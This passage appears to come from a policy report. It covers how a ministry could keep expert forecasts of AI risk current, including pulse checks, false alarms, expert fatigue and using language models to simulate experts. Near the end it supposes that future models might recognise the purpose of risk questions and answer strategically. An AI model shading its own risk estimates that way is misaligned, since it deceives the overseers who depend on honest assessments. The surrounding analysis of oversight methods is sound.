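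A trigger that automatically starts a review but leaves the policy to ministers is more realistic. The ministry should set aside the 40 days of staff time in advance, or the review will have to compete with more urgent work. It also needs a quick way to reject false alarms. If each of the eight signs has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each of the six checks, the ministry should expect 2.4 false alarms. Responding to them with full revisions would take 96 days, more than all the pulse checks and assumption reviews together. Spending a day or two on confirming each alarm would save most of that time.

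Tired experts are harder to detect because they may keep answering. Warning signs include more round numbers, shorter comments and forecasts identical to the previous quarter's. Hurried answers can also be badly wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues twice asked participants to estimate existential risk if two AI disasters occurred within three years of each other, the second larger than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate was 37 per cent when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17 per cent, below their starting estimate, when they spent about an hour. The disasters had first looked like a serious warning but now seemed mildly reassuring, perhaps because some participants expected them to frighten governments into acting.

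This is why the schedule has only four forecasting questions per quarter. If the experts still seem tired, the ministry should cut questions before it cuts the time for each one.

People may also keep using the long report after its assumptions have lapsed. Someone preparing a budget bid in month 20 may quote a forecast from month 6 without knowing that the assumption behind it lapsed in month 12. The ministry can search its recent papers for citations of the report and count how many rely on expired judgements. A correction in the latest pulse check won't reach everyone who has saved the original, so staff should mark expired judgements in the report itself and tell the teams that have used them.

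### Could AI make long exercises quick enough to repeat?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 22 participants spent very roughly 1,200 hours in total on their eight-week project, judging by the median for each group. A ministry couldn't ask for that every quarter, but it could hold a much shorter exercise, like the two-day workshop where Metaculus brought forecasters and subject experts together to evaluate policies on AI risk. Two days leave little time to investigate, though, so participants will mostly repeat what they already think.

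Language models could take over some of the work. They can draft questions, check answers for contradictions and summarise comments, as one did in the MIT-led Delphi study. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes the use of AI in a dispute between scientists. In *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), the American think tank SCSP found that no AI system could yet predict geopolitical crises reliably. It considered tracking indicators and identifying possible scenarios the most promising uses.

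Suppose such help saved 60 of the 250 staff days in the long exercise and shortened it from five months to three and a half. The ministry could then repeat it every year, but not every quarter, because the experts would still need time to think and answer.

Replacing the experts with language models would save far more time. According to Jackson and colleagues, researchers have already used language models to simulate experts when modelling AI-related cyber risk. Some of the simulated estimates correlate closely with those of human experts. Workshop participants wanted to know whether this could work more widely, because people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce and expensive.

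Correlation is a weak test, however. If human experts rate three risks at 1, 5 and 10 per cent and a model rates them at 2, 10 and 20, the correlation is perfect even though each of the model's figures is twice the experts'. A ministry could use the model's ranking, but it would overspend if it relied on the percentages. It is also unclear which humans the model should match. One group in the institute's study gave a figure for existential risk by 2100 that was more than 150 times as high as the other group's.

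Jackson and colleagues also describe problems with the models themselves. The models do better on subjects common in their training data, and different models can give different answers to the same question. Asking one model to play 30 experts may make its answers look more varied, but the 30 share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes. Using AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI systems is also circular, especially if future models recognise what the questions are for and answer strategically. Even if the estimates were accurate, ministers and the public might not accept them as readily as those of human experts.

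These doubts don't rule out a limited trial. In month 4, the ministry could put the same questions to its 30 experts and to models from several companies, then keep both sets of answers. The models could answer again before each pulse check, which would take perhaps two more staff days. Staff would look mainly at how far the models' answers had moved since month 4, because a constant bias would affect the earlier and later answers similarly. A large change would be a reason to consult the human experts early. The ministry should also consult them at least once when the models' answers have barely moved, because otherwise it wouldn't find out what the models had missed.
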